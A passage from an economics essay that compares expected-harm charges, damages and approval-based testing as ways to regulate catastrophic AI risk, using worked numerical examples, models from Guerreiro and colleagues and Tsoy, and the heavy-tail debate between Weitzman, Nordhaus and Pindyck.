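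If the deployment earned $2bn, the developer would go ahead despite a flat $1bn charge, and society would gain $1bn a year. If the developer took care, society would gain $1.2bn. So for a very profitable AI system, the flat charge raises revenue for the state but doesn't affect whether the developer deploys the system or how carefully it does so.

For the original $900m deployment, a solvent developer begins to take care when the chance of suit reaches 60%, the threshold p*. Damages are better than the best flat charge by $100m a year above that threshold, and worse by the same amount below it. A start-up that could pay $10bn is well below the threshold even if victims are certain to sue. A developer that could pay the full $100bn, as Anthropic probably could, might be on either side, depending on how easily victims could prove their case. A regulator that can't observe care might therefore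 want a flat charge for poor developers and damages for rich ones.

### Care before and after deployment

A care-sensitive charge solves the problem only for precautions that a regulator can check. Shavell's examples of precautions for an oil tanker include a sonar system and a pilot boat to guide it into port. An inspector can see the sonar before the voyage but can't yet check whether the captain will hire the pilot boat.

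Some of an AI developer's precautions, like the sonar, can be checked before deployment. Outside testers can check whether the system refuses dangerous requests, and inspectors can examine the controls against theft of the model and the rules on who may use it and what tools it may operate. Training methods are harder to verify, because inspectors would depend largely on the developer's records. After deployment, the developer also has to watch for misuse, investigate warnings, repair faults and shut the system down quickly if something goes badly wrong. At the time of deployment, the regulator can check only that there is a plan for this later work and a team to carry it out.

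Suppose the $300m programme has two halves. Safeguards installed before deployment cost $150m a year and reduce the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.7%. Monitoring after deployment costs another $150m a year and reduces it further, to 0.5%. If the charge reflects only the safeguards, installing them lowers it from $1bn to $700m, so the developer installs them and gains $150m after their cost. It skips the monitoring, which would not lower the charge. Society also gains $150m, three quarters of the $200m it would gain from the full programme.

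The regulator might instead charge $500m from the start if the developer promises to monitor. The developer could then break the promise and keep $250m. The discount would also lead it to go ahead with any similar deployment that earned more than $650m, even though an unmonitored deployment benefits society only if it earns more than $850m.

One reply is to reprice the charge during deployment, raising it from $500m back to $700m a year if inspectors find that nobody is watching the alerts. Skipping the monitoring saves the developer $150m, and being caught costs it $200m if it has to repay the discount for the whole year. The developer therefore has a financial reason to keep monitoring only if the chance of being caught within the year exceeds 75%. An added penalty would allow less frequent inspection, but it would be a fine for breaking a promise rather than a payment for expected harm.

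Repricing may not be possible once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone can then copy and run the model, and there may be no continuing service to monitor. The regulator then has to charge upfront for all the harm it expects from the copies, including those whose users will remove the safeguards.

Repricing also comes too late to encourage a developer to respond to a disaster. Suppose an attack using the system has begun, and a $1bn emergency effort would cut the harm from $100bn to $50bn. The developer has already paid this year's charge and gets none of it back by helping. If it were liable for damages and could pay them in full, the effort would save it $50bn in damages. If it could pay only $10bn, neither the charge nor damages would give it a reason to act, because even the reduced damages would exceed what it could pay.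 It might still act to protect its reputation or because it wanted to help.

### Passing the test without taking care

The regulator can't observe the chance of disaster directly, and disasters are too rare to wait and see whether the charge works. The charge therefore has to depend on something regulators can measure now, such as the share of dangerous requests the system refuses. A developer may find ways to improve its score without reducing the risk.

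The developer could train the system on questions that resemble the official test, so that it refuses those but answers the same questions when they are worded differently. It might give testers a version with stricter filters than the one customers use. Or it could do well on whatever the regulator counts, such as hours of testing or the number of safety staff, while giving the staff no power to delay a release. Some of this might not be deliberate, since engineers naturally work on the faults their tests reveal.

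Suppose that for $50m a year the developer can make a careless system pass as a careful one. It then pays a $500m charge and keeps $350m, compared with $100m if it takes care. Society loses $150m a year, which is worse than the $100m it would lose with no charge, because the $50m spent on the deception is wasted. A flat $1bn charge would at least have stopped the deployment. In this case the care-sensitive charge works only if deceiving the regulator costs more than the $300m programme, or if the regulator catches more than half of the developers who try and makes them repay the $500m discount.

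A regulator that suspects cheating could raise the charge for every developer that passes, but this hurts honest developers most. If half of the systems that pass are actually careless, the average expected harm across all that pass is $750m. At that charge, an honest developer would lose $150m by deploying, so it doesn't deploy, while a cheat still makes $100m. Once the honest developers leave, the remaining systems each have an expected harm of $1bn, and when the regulator raises the charge to match, the cheats leave too. The charge then has the same effect as the flat $1bn charge it was meant to improve on.

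Inspectors can make tests harder to fake by testing the system that customers use, changing the questions each time and arriving unannounced. Outsiders can also check a limit on who can use a dangerous capability fairly easily, but not a claim about the model's inner workings. It may therefore be better to give large discounts for a few precautions that are hard to fake and none for the rest, even though developers would then neglect the rest. Under damages, a developer would have to pay for the actual harm, so it would gain nothing by passing a test it didn't deserve to pass.

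### Who bears the charge

Faivre and Cen list measurement, leakage and incidence among the difficulties of taxing AI. Leakage means that the taxed activity moves elsewhere. Incidence is about who ultimately bears the tax, which may not be the company that pays it. In the example, the developer already charges users everything the system is worth to them, so it can't raise its price and bears the whole charge. Where developers compete and earn little profit, customers would bear most of the charge through higher prices.

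The charge is meant to raise prices, because higher prices reduce the use of a dangerous product. Developers still have a reason to take care when prices rise, as long as the charge is lower for careful developers. A careful developer has to recover $800m a year for the programme and the charge, while a careless rival has to recover $1bn, so the careful developer can undercut it. Under a flat charge, the careless developer could undercut the careful one by $300m, because it wouldn't pay for the programme.

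Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies how AI companies pass on liability. In the paper's setup, one provider of a large language model sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training. The firms negotiate their access fees, may do more training themselves, and then compete for customers. Only the firms are liable when the chatbot goes wrong, for example by giving unqualified legal advice, though Tsoy makes the provider liable too in an appendix.

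If the law only transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, access fees rise but safety investment and profits don't change. Suppose the firms expect to pay $50m a year for accidents, and a new law makes the provider pay $20m of that. The chatbot is now worth $20m more to the firms and costs the provider $20m more to supply, so they agree to raise fees by $20m, which leaves both sides' profits unchanged. Safety investment stays the same because reducing accidents still saves the firms and the provider the same total amount.

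An expected-harm charge for harm to outsiders would usually be a new cost, and in Tsoy's model new liability does affect safety. Tsoy sets the highest price any customer would pay at 1. Let w be the cost of running the model, a the firm's other costs per unit if the model were perfectly trained, and b the accident costs that further training can reduce. Investment in safety rises with the product (1 − a − w)b. New liability for the provider changes this product to (1 − a − a_p − w)(b + b_p), where a_p is the part of the liability that training cannot remove and b_p is the part it can reduce. Investment in safety therefore rises with b_p, because training becomes more valuable, and falls with a_p, because the business shrinks.

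Tsoy doesn't model an expected-harm charge, but the formula suggests its effect. A flat charge on each unit of use adds only to a_p. If it reduced the first bracket by a tenth, the product would also fall by a tenth, and investment in safety would fall too. A care-sensitive charge that reduced the first bracket by the same amount but doubled the avoidable cost would raise the product by 80%. In Shavell's model a flat charge fails to encourage care, but here it slightly discourages the care companies were already taking for their own reasons.

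How the developer bills its customers also affects how much they use the model. If it charges for each token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, a higher fee leads customers to use the model less. If it charges a fixed subscription, customers who have subscribed have no reason to use it less. A developer could therefore pay a charge based on use and pass it on through subscription fees, with little effect on how much its customers use the model.

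Tsoy's results assume a single provider, though Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower the fees without changing investment. The results also assume that the firms are alike, that access to the provider's model doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business, and that enforcement is perfect, so nobody passes an audit by cheating. The liability result applies to fees per token and assumes that a liable provider can bargain over how much safety training each firm does, which the provider might be unable to check in practice. The analysis covers ordinary errors, whose frequency falls predictably with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risk.

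The result about transferred liability probably fails for catastrophes, because a small firm can't pay the full damages. Suppose a company with $10m runs a service on a large developer's model, and the service has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1bn of harm. The company expects to pay $10,000 a year in damages, but a developer that could pay in full would expect to pay $1m. Moving the liability to the developer would create a cost that neither firm had counted before, which would give the developer a reason to make the model safer. Under an expected-harm charge of $1m a year, it would matter less which firm had to pay, because the small company could afford it too.

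## What if the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk?

Suppose the regulator still believes that a careless deployment has a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm, but the developer puts the chance at 0.1%. The developer can pay the full $100bn, and victims are certain to sue. It expects to pay $100m a year in damages without care and $50m with care, so it won't spend $300m on the safety programme. A developer that agreed with the regulator but could pay only $10bn would expect to pay the same amounts. Underestimating the risk tenfold therefore weakens the incentive from damages as much as being unable to pay nine tenths of the harm.

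A care-sensitive charge still gives this developer a reason to take care. The regulator charges $1bn without care and $500m with it, so the programme saves the developer $500m whatever the developer thinks of the risk. The developer therefore takes care and keeps $100m a year, even if it considers the charge absurd.

If the risk really is 1%, a developer facing damages makes the right decision only when its own estimate is between 0.6% and 1.2%. With a lower estimate it drops the programme, and with a higher one it gives up the deployment. Under the charge, the decision is right only when the regulator's estimate is in that range, and the developer's own estimate doesn't matter.

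Under negligence, a developer can be somewhat more optimistic and still take care, because a careful developer owes nothing. It takes care as long as it puts the risk above 0.3%. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, finds more generally that the level of care depends on the injurer's beliefs under strict liability and on the victim's under negligence. Franzoni nevertheless recommends strict liability for an optimistic injurer, with damages set above the harm. In the example, damages for a $100bn disaster would have to be between $600bn and $1.2tn, which even the richest developer could hardly pay.

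### A first release to learn about the risk

Guerreiro and colleagues built their March 2025 model around this kind of disagreement. One developer has a finished system that N households might use. In the first period, it chooses how many of them to sell to. In the second, it uses what the first release revealed to decide whether to release the system fully or withdraw it.

A user will pay at most v, which already accounts for the risks to that user. Each user also causes harm of φ² to every household, so µ users cause each household harm of φ²µ. Nobody knows φ² in advance. The harm in the first period can also differ from φ²µ by a random amount, because some consequences take time to appear.

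A test release to µ₁ users produces information with probability π(µ₁) = (µ₁/κ)^α, so a test on κ users is certain to produce it. If κ is 100 million and α is ½, a test on 1 million users has a 10% chance of producing information, and a test on 25 million has a 50% chance. Both sides revise their beliefs only if the test produces information, and some uncertainty remains even then.

E_s is an average under society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and E_d is an average under the developer's beliefs. The model assumes that E_d(φ²) is no higher than E_s(φ²) and that neither side changes its mind merely because the other disagrees.

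Suppose that 100m people would each pay $9 for the system in each period, and the regulator expects each user to cause $14 of harm to outsiders. A successful test would show whether the harm is $4 or $24 per user. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, while the developer is 90% sure the harm is $4. The regulator estimates that immediate full release would cost society a net $500m. But if a test showed that the harm was only $4, release in the second period would be worth $500m.

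It is therefore worth testing the system on some people even though society expects to lose $5 on each of them. Let G_s be the value per user that society expects from the second period if the test is informative, counting a withdrawal as zero. In the example, it is half of $5, or $2.50. If β is the weight on the second period and 1 − β the weight on the first, the best test size satisfies

π′(µ₁) × [β/(1 − β)] × N × G_s = (N + 1)E_s(φ²) − v.

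The left side is the value of what one more test user is likely to reveal, and the right side is society's expected loss on that user. With equal weights on the two periods, the best test has 6.25m users and a 25% chance of an informative result. This test is worth $31m to society on average.

In a May 2026 version of the paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real case of a developer restricting a release. They describe the project, a limited release of the Claude Mythos model that began in April 2026, as a way to learn about the risks before wider deployment. In their economic model, a developer that pays nothing for harm to others would restrict a release only if its own share of the harm exceeded the price. That is very unlikely with millions of households, so Anthropic presumably had other reasons, such as its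 reputation, possible lawsuits or concern for other people.

### Damages and charges in the model

The after-the-fact tax in the model is the same as full damages:

T = N × e²,

where e² is the harm each household actually suffers. If the developer shares society's beliefs, its expected profit after this tax equals the value of the release to society, so it chooses the right amount of testing and the right final release (Proposition 3).

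An optimistic developer expects to pay less in damages, so it values a release to µ users more than society does, by (N + 1)[E_s(φ²) − E_d(φ²)]µ. In the example, it expects $6 of harm per user rather than $14, and so expects to make $3 per user after paying damages. It therefore skips the test and releases the system to all 100m people at once.

The before-the-fact tax replaces the actual harm with the harm that society expects:

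T = N × E_s(φ²) × µ.

For the final release, this is almost exactly right. The developer's only remaining error is about the harm it will itself suffer as one of N + 1 parties. Adding [E_s(φ²) − E_d(φ²)]µ to the tax corrects this error. With 100m households, the addition is at most one hundred-millionth of the main charge, even if the developer believes its system is harmless. The May 2026 version adds a term, χ, for how much the developer suffers from the harm. If χ is zero, the final release needs no correction.

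But the charge alone doesn't correct the amount of testing. The developer in the example now loses $5 on each test user, just as society does, but it is far more confident that the test will end in a profitable release. Its own figure for the value of an informative test, G_d, is 90% of $5, or $4.50 per user. It tests on 20.25m people, more than three times as many as society would choose. To correct this, the state has to add a further sum to the charge for the first period:

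[β/(1 − β)] × π(µ₁) × N × (G_d − G_s).

This sum doesn't become negligible as the population grows, because the value of a later release grows with it. For a test on 6.25m users, the ordinary charge is $87.5m and the addition is $50m. (The March version's main text puts beliefs from before the test into the formula for later profits. The May version correctly uses the beliefs that society will hold after the test.)

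With both corrections, the developer makes every decision as society would (Proposition 4). However, the regulator has to know what the developer believes. A more optimistic developer owes more, so if the regulator asked, the developer would claim to be more worried than it was.

Proposition 5 gives the best tax when the regulator can't see the developer's beliefs and charges the same rate for each user. The final release decision is still right, whatever the developer believes, because the regulator charges nothing for a system that society wants and takes the whole price of one that it doesn't. For the test, the regulator has to choose a single rate that works reasonably well for developers with different beliefs. Suppose half of developers share the regulator's view and half are optimists like the one in the example. Because the regulator charges nothing once a test has shown that the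 harm is low, a developer would keep the full $9 per user from the later release, not $5. Testing is therefore worth more to every developer than to society, and the best rate for the test is about $22.63 per user, well above the $14 charge. At that rate, the optimists test on too many people (8.8m) and the others on too few (2.7m).

### A limit on testing, then approval

A regulator can avoid the problem by deciding how many users the test includes. In Proposition 6, it limits the first release to the number of users that society would choose. After the test, it uses society's beliefs to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. Every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the limit allows, so they all test on exactly that many. The regulator needs to know the price, the likely harm and how informative the test will be, but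 not the developer's beliefs.

By the regulator's estimates, the results for the optimistic developer are:

| Rule | Users in the first period | Value to society over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| No payment and no limit | 100m | −$1bn |
| Damages, paid in full | 100m | −$250m |
| Charge equal to expected harm | 20.25m | +$11m |
| Charge corrected for the developer's beliefs | 6.25m | +$31m |
| Limit on testing, then approval | 6.25m | +$31m |

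Regulators already work this way in other fields. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the "regulatory sandbox" that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2015, where companies test new financial products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. American and German authorities have run similar pilot programmes for self-driving cars.

Testing with approval is better only than a tax that charges the same rate for every user, and the difference can be small. An appendix to the paper describes another tax that does just as well as testing with approval. It takes more than all of the developer's revenue unless the developer chooses exactly the right number of test users, so it is effectively a limit. In the example with two kinds of developer, the best single-rate tax achieves an average of $28.9m, against $31.25m for the limit. These figures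 are invented, but they suggest that choosing between a well-designed tax and a limit may matter much less than not relying on damages alone when developers are very optimistic.

The paper's recommendation has also changed. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough to reach the best outcome, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close when testing was cheap. Disagreement about the risk is absent from the summary of that version but became central to later versions.

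### When a test can't settle the disagreement

Approval does better than the ordinary charge because the developer can reverse the first release and learn from it. If the developer can't reverse the release, as when it publishes a model's weights, testing has no value for later decisions. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should then allow any system whose benefits exceed the harm the regulator expects, and forbid the rest. A charge equal to expected harm leads to the same decisions, except for the tiny correction for the developer's own share. So in this model, approval has no real advantage over the charge for an irreversible release if the developer can pay.

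In the main model, the developer can always pay. In an appendix, where everyone shares the same beliefs, it pays at most its revenue in each period. Damages then fail to give the right incentives in either period. The charge still leads to the right final release decision, because it exceeds the revenue only if the system shouldn't be released anyway. But the developer tests on too many people (Proposition 7). In the example, each test user brings in $9 and adds $14 to the charge, but the state can collect only the $9. Testing therefore costs the developer nothing, so the developer might as well test on all 100m people. The state could prevent this by making the developer pay from its other assets before the test begins.

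In the model, harm is also proportional to the number of users, so a small test carries a small risk. This is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but much less so for a system that could help someone start an epidemic, since one of the test users might start one. Limiting the release to trusted organizations would reduce that danger, but it would also reveal less about what criminals would do with the system.

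If the dispute is about a rare disaster, waiting to see whether it happens will reveal very little. Suppose someone thinks the regulator's annual estimate of 1% and the developer's of 0.1% are equally likely to be right. After ten years without a disaster, they should still give the regulator's estimate a 48% chance of being right, and after a hundred years, 29%. People may well become more confident in the technology's safety than these figures justify. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) observes that when a technology's harms come in rare, extreme events, the absence of disasters makes people steadily more optimistic about its safety.

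Testers can instead look for dangerous abilities directly. The March 2025 paper counts red-teaming, in which hired experts search a system for weaknesses, as a form of testing. If the experts find that the system can attack a bank, the developer and the regulator learn this without anyone losing money. But they could agree about what the system can do and still disagree about how likely a criminal is to use it that way.

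The model makes two other simplifications that favour testing and approval. First, the developer can't take care, so approval only has to decide who may use the system. In the $300m example, a regulator would have to make the safety programme a condition of approval, whereas a care-sensitive charge gives the developer a reason to adopt it. Second, expected harm equals the variance of φ, and the formulas work only if that variance is finite. The May 2026 version allows beliefs about φ to include catastrophes, but the average cost under those beliefs must still be finite.

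### When the developer is right

These results all depend on judging outcomes by society's beliefs. The May 2026 version states this choice and follows earlier economists in making it. Franzoni avoids taking a side by using two tests of efficiency. The first is whether a change would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off, with each person judging by their own beliefs. The second also excludes gains that exist only because people are, in effect, betting against each other.

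The choice matters because the developer could be right. In the $300m example, a solvent developer that puts the risk at 0.1% deploys without care under damages and with care under the charge. The value to society each year is:

| | Actual risk without care is 1% | Actual risk without care is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | −$100m | +$800m |
| Charge based on the regulator's 1% | +$100m | +$550m |

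The charge gains society $200m if the regulator is right and costs it $250m if the developer is right, because the safety programme is then mostly a waste of money. If these are the only two possibilities, the charge is better only when the regulator's figure is more than 56% likely to be right.

Damages have a stronger advantage if developers know things about their own systems that the regulator doesn't. Suppose the regulator can't tell two systems apart and puts the risk of each at 1%, but their developers know that one has a risk of 0.1% and the other 1.9%. Under damages, the developer of the safe system deploys it without the unnecessary programme. The developer of the dangerous one doesn't deploy, because it would expect to lose $350m even if it took care. Society gains $800m. Under the charge, both developers take care and deploy, and society gains only $200m. *Liability for Harm versus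 Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) puts such differences in knowledge first among four considerations in choosing between liability and safety regulation.

In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues accept much of this argument. They expect damages to work well if developers know far more than regulators, the two sides don't disagree much, and courts can enforce payment. They link this view of developers to the American reliance on lawsuits. The European Union's AI Act, with its bans and testing schemes, looks more like the policy their model recommends.

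The developer's greater knowledge doesn't always favour damages, though. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the developer learns about its technology privately, and the regulator doesn't know how that learning works. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best policy combines a fixed tax with a strict limit on quantity. The regulator should change the limit only when its own view of the technology's safety changes.

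A regulator or insurer could also dramatically overestimate the chance or severity of an AI catastrophe, a possibility that *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises. If the regulator in the $300m example estimated a 1% risk at 10%, it would charge even a careful developer $5bn a year. No developer would deploy, and society would lose a system worth $100m a year. Requiring approval would have the same result, because the regulator would refuse permission based on the same estimate. Damages would avoid this problem, because a court awards them only for harm that has happened.

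A regulator would find it hard to tell whether a developer's low estimate of the risk came from knowledge or optimism. Even if developers' estimates are right on average, the companies that go ahead with a dangerous system will tend to be the ones that underestimate its risk, because the others hold back. A developer could show the regulator its test results and security records, and the regulator could lower the charge if it found them convincing. The developer would have less to show if its confidence rested mainly on a judgement that nobody would misuse the system.

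## What does a heavy tail do to expected harm?

In the $300m example, the developer and the regulator disagree about one number, the chance of a $100bn disaster. But actual AI accidents could cost anything from a few million dollars to many trillions. To set an expected-harm charge, a regulator has to know how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows, including for harms larger than any that have happened so far.

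### The Pareto distribution

Economists often describe large losses with the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum harm, m, and a tail index, α, which says how fast the probability of larger harms falls. The chance that an incident does more than h of harm, for any h above m, is

P(H > h) = (m/h)^α.

A harm ten times larger is a hundred times rarer if α is 2, but only about thirteen times rarer if α is 1.1.

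To find the average harm, add up, for each dollar, the chance that the harm exceeds that dollar. Every incident does at least m of harm, and above m the chances add up to m/(α − 1). The average is therefore

E(H) = m + m/(α − 1) = αm/(α − 1).

This formula works only if α is greater than 1. When α is 1, a harm ten times larger is ten times rarer. Every tenfold range of harm, such as $10m to $100m or $1tn to $10tn, then adds the same amount to the average. The total grows without limit as larger ranges are included, so the average is infinite, as it is for any α below 1.

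The same method gives the part of expected harm that a developer can't pay for. Let A be its payable limit. The chances for all the dollars above A add up to m^α × A^(1 − α)/(α − 1). Dividing this by the average harm gives the share above the limit:

share above A = (m/A)^(α − 1)/α.

Suppose that m is $10m and the developer can pay at most $10bn for an incident:

| Tail index α | Average harm per incident | Chance that an incident exceeds $10bn | Share of expected harm above the limit |
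|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20m | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | $30m | 1 in 32,000 | 2% |
| 1.1 | $110m | 1 in 2,000 | 46% |

If α is 1.5 or more, a developer with $10bn can pay for nearly all of the harm it should expect to cause, because losses above $10bn add little to the average. An expected-harm charge would then need some other justification, such as the difficulty of suing. If α is 1.1, the same developer would leave almost half of its expected harm unpaid. Having more money helps little, since a start-up that can pay $1bn leaves 57% unpaid and a developer that can pay $130bn, about as much as Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, still leaves 35% unpaid.

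The charge is hardest to set when the tail is heaviest, which is also when liability for actual damages works least well. If the regulator thinks α is 2 and it is really 1.9, its estimate of the average harm will be only about $1m too low. But if the true value is 1.1, a regulator that estimates 1.2 will put the average at $60m instead of $110m, and one that estimates 1.05 will put it at $210m.

Such errors could easily make the charge worse than damages. Suppose a deployment earns $900m a year and causes ten incidents a year on average. If α is 1.1, expected harm is $1.1bn a year and the deployment should not go ahead. A developer with a $10bn limit would pay about $600m a year in damages on average, so it would deploy. A correct charge of $1.1bn would stop it. But a regulator that believed α was 1.5 would charge only $300m, half what the developer would have paid in damages. If the regulator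 made the opposite mistake, charging $1.1bn when α was really 1.5, society would lose a deployment worth $600m a year net of expected harm.

### Why past losses mislead

When losses have a heavy tail, averaging past losses usually underestimates expected harm. Enormous losses account for much of the true average, and most samples contain too few of them or none.

Suppose a regulator has records of 1,000 incidents that each did at least $10m of harm. If α is 1.5, the average of these losses will typically be about $29m, close to the true average of $30m. If α is 1.1, it will typically be about $60m, although the true average is $110m. When α is between 1 and 2, the chance that the average of a large sample falls below the true average is roughly 1/α, so about 91% of samples would be too low if α is 1.1. The other 9% contain at least one very large loss, and their averages may be far too high.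 A regulator that relied on past losses would therefore probably charge too little for years and then, after a disaster, too much.

More data reduces the error very slowly. The largest of n losses is typically around m × n^(1/α), so it adds about m × n^(1/α − 1) to the average. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error shrinks at the same rate as this contribution, so the regulator needs 10^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data to reduce the error tenfold. That is 1,000 times as much if α is 1.5 and 100 billion times if α is 1.1. For a thin-tailed quantity, such as people's heights, the regulator would need only 100 times as much.

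A statistician would do better to estimate α from all the losses and calculate the average from the formula. With n incidents, the standard error of α is about α/√n. If the true α is 1.1, the estimate from 100 incidents would usually fall between 0.88 and 1.32, so the regulator could conclude that the average harm was anything from $41m to infinity. With 10,000 incidents, the range would narrow to between $92m and $138m. But this method assumes that the same α applies to a $10m fraud and a $10tn catastrophe. The two probably have quite different causes, so the regulator could not learn much about the catastrophe from 10,000 frauds.

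Climate science has a similar problem. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits two distributions to the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The heavy-tailed Pareto distribution gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, while the thin-tailed normal distribution gives less than one in a million. It is hard to tell from evidence about moderate warming which distribution is right.

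### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had already argued that this kind of ignorance can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His main example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) is global warming, but the argument applies to any catastrophe whose possible size has no known limit.

Let C be society's future consumption after all damage, with present consumption set at 1, and suppose Y = ln C follows a normal distribution. If people knew the distribution's spread, they could safely ignore the most extreme falls in consumption, because these would be extremely unlikely. But people have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has a fat tail.

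Weitzman combines this with a standard assumption about welfare, that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. Its value is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures society's aversion to risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much after consumption has halved. As Y falls, the value of a dollar rises exponentially but the probability falls only as a power of Y, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has to make the future slightly safer.

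Weitzman avoids an infinite result by assuming that consumption can't fall below a floor, which represents the end of civilization. He links the floor to the value people place on avoiding death. If η is 2 and a life is worth a hundred times a person's annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If civilization is worth ten times as much as a life, the floor is about 0.1%. The result is finite, but it grows without limit as the value placed on survival grows, no matter how many observations people have. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. The answer could depend more on the floor, which economists can barely estimate, than on anything they have measured.

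An expected-harm charge can have the same problem without any assumption about risk aversion. Suppose the regulator thinks α is equally likely to be 2 or 1.1. Expected harm is then the average of $20m and $110m, which is $65m per incident. If the regulator used the midpoint, an α of 1.55, it would get only $28m. If it gave even a 1% chance to an α of 1 or less, expected harm would be infinite. The heaviest tail the regulator considers possible can therefore determine the whole charge.

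### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of climate costs, accepts that extreme events can matter a great deal but doubts that the conditions of the dismal theorem often hold. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) distinguishes weak from strong "tail dominance". For example, officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build might first plan for earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then consider rarer and larger ones. Under weak tail dominance, the rarer earthquakes increase the safe distance, but it eventually levels off. Under strong tail dominance, the only kind the dismal theorem describes, the distance keeps growing and there is no best policy.

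Nordhaus objects most to the assumption that losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10tn. Under Weitzman's original assumption about welfare, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. People don't behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should. Nordhaus also points out that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would have no bearing on how much to spend on stopping the others. Similarly, an AI charge should count only the harm that a deployment adds, excluding any catastrophe that would have happened without it.

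He also looks for evidence of very fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, he estimates a Pareto exponent of 4.2. With an exponent of 3, he calculates that the theorem would need an η of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate drops to 2.4, with a standard error of about 0.75. The tail seems to get fatter further out, where there are fewer observations. If so, an index estimated from ordinary losses would make extreme losses look rarer than they are. These exponents describe how far whole economies shrank, so they can't be used as values of α for the dollar losses from AI incidents.

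In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck keeps the fat tail and instead limits the value of an extra dollar, which he assumes rises with temperature up to some point and then stays constant. He compares a fat-tailed Pareto distribution of warming with a thin-tailed exponential one. In both, the chance of at least 4.5°C is about 10%, but the chance of at least 10°C is 4.1% in the Pareto distribution and 0.7% in the exponential.

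With η at 2, his formulas give these expected values for an extra dollar, which is worth 1 if there is no warming:

| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10 | 8 |
| 15°C | 13 | 17 |
| 30°C | 13 | 28 |

With a low limit, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself. But his results also support part of Weitzman's argument. With a fat tail, raising the limit from 15°C to 30°C increases the justified spending by about two thirds, and Pindyck knows of no data that would test one distribution against the other.

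The replies are convincing about the infinity, which Weitzman didn't take literally, but less convincing against his claim that the final number depends on a limit nobody knows how to choose. A regulator could answer Nordhaus's asteroid example by putting a finite value on human survival, but would still have to choose that value.

### The choice of a cap

No accident can destroy more than there is to lose, so a regulator could reasonably cap the harm it counts. If K is the cap, the average harm becomes

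E[min(H, K)] = m + [m/(α − 1)] × [1 − (m/K)^(α − 1)].

When α is exactly 1, the average is m × [1 + ln(K/m)]. The cap keeps the average finite for every α, but it also affects the charge.

The regulator might choose $200bn, or $100tn, which is roughly a year of world output. It might also try to include the value of everyone's life. Weitzman's rough figure of a hundred times annual consumption per life suggests a cap of very roughly $10,000tn. With m still at $10m, the average harm per incident is:

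| Tail index α | $200bn cap | $100tn cap | $10,000tn cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| 1.5 | $30m | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| 1.1 | $73m | $90m | $97m | $110m |
| 1 | $109m | $171m | $217m | Infinite |
| 0.9 | $179m | $411m | $704m | Infinite |

The cap makes almost no difference to the charge if α is 1.5 or more. If α is 0.9, the charge under the highest cap is almost four times the charge under the lowest. Even when the average is finite without a cap, part of it may come from harm too large to be possible. At an α of 1.1, about a fifth of the uncapped average comes from harm beyond $100tn.

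The $200bn figure comes from *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes compulsory insurance and a limit on liability for AI catastrophes. Trout argues that a limit much higher than $200bn would probably not make developers more careful and would only reduce how much they deploy. A limit would also keep insurance affordable. The paper gives no calculation to support the claim about care. Less deployment may not be a drawback if the deployments that stop are the ones that would do society more harm than good.

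Setting a low cap on the harm counted in an expected-harm charge would bring back the weakness of damages. A charge that counts harm only up to $200bn equals the average damages paid by a developer that can pay $200bn and is always sued, so the developer would get no discount for reducing a $5tn disaster to $1tn. Losses in the trillions do happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States about $20tn, a hundred times the cap.

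A cap based on everything people could lose avoids this problem, but it requires the regulator to put a price on human extinction. The regulator also has to decide which losses to count. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with direct damage of around $100bn could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years if investors and insurers withdrew. Including such indirect losses could change the charge more than switching from one plausible α to another.

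### Should the charge exceed expected harm?

A charge equal to expected harm is the same for a 1% chance of losing $100bn as for a certain loss of $1bn. A risk-averse society might want a higher charge for the 1% chance.

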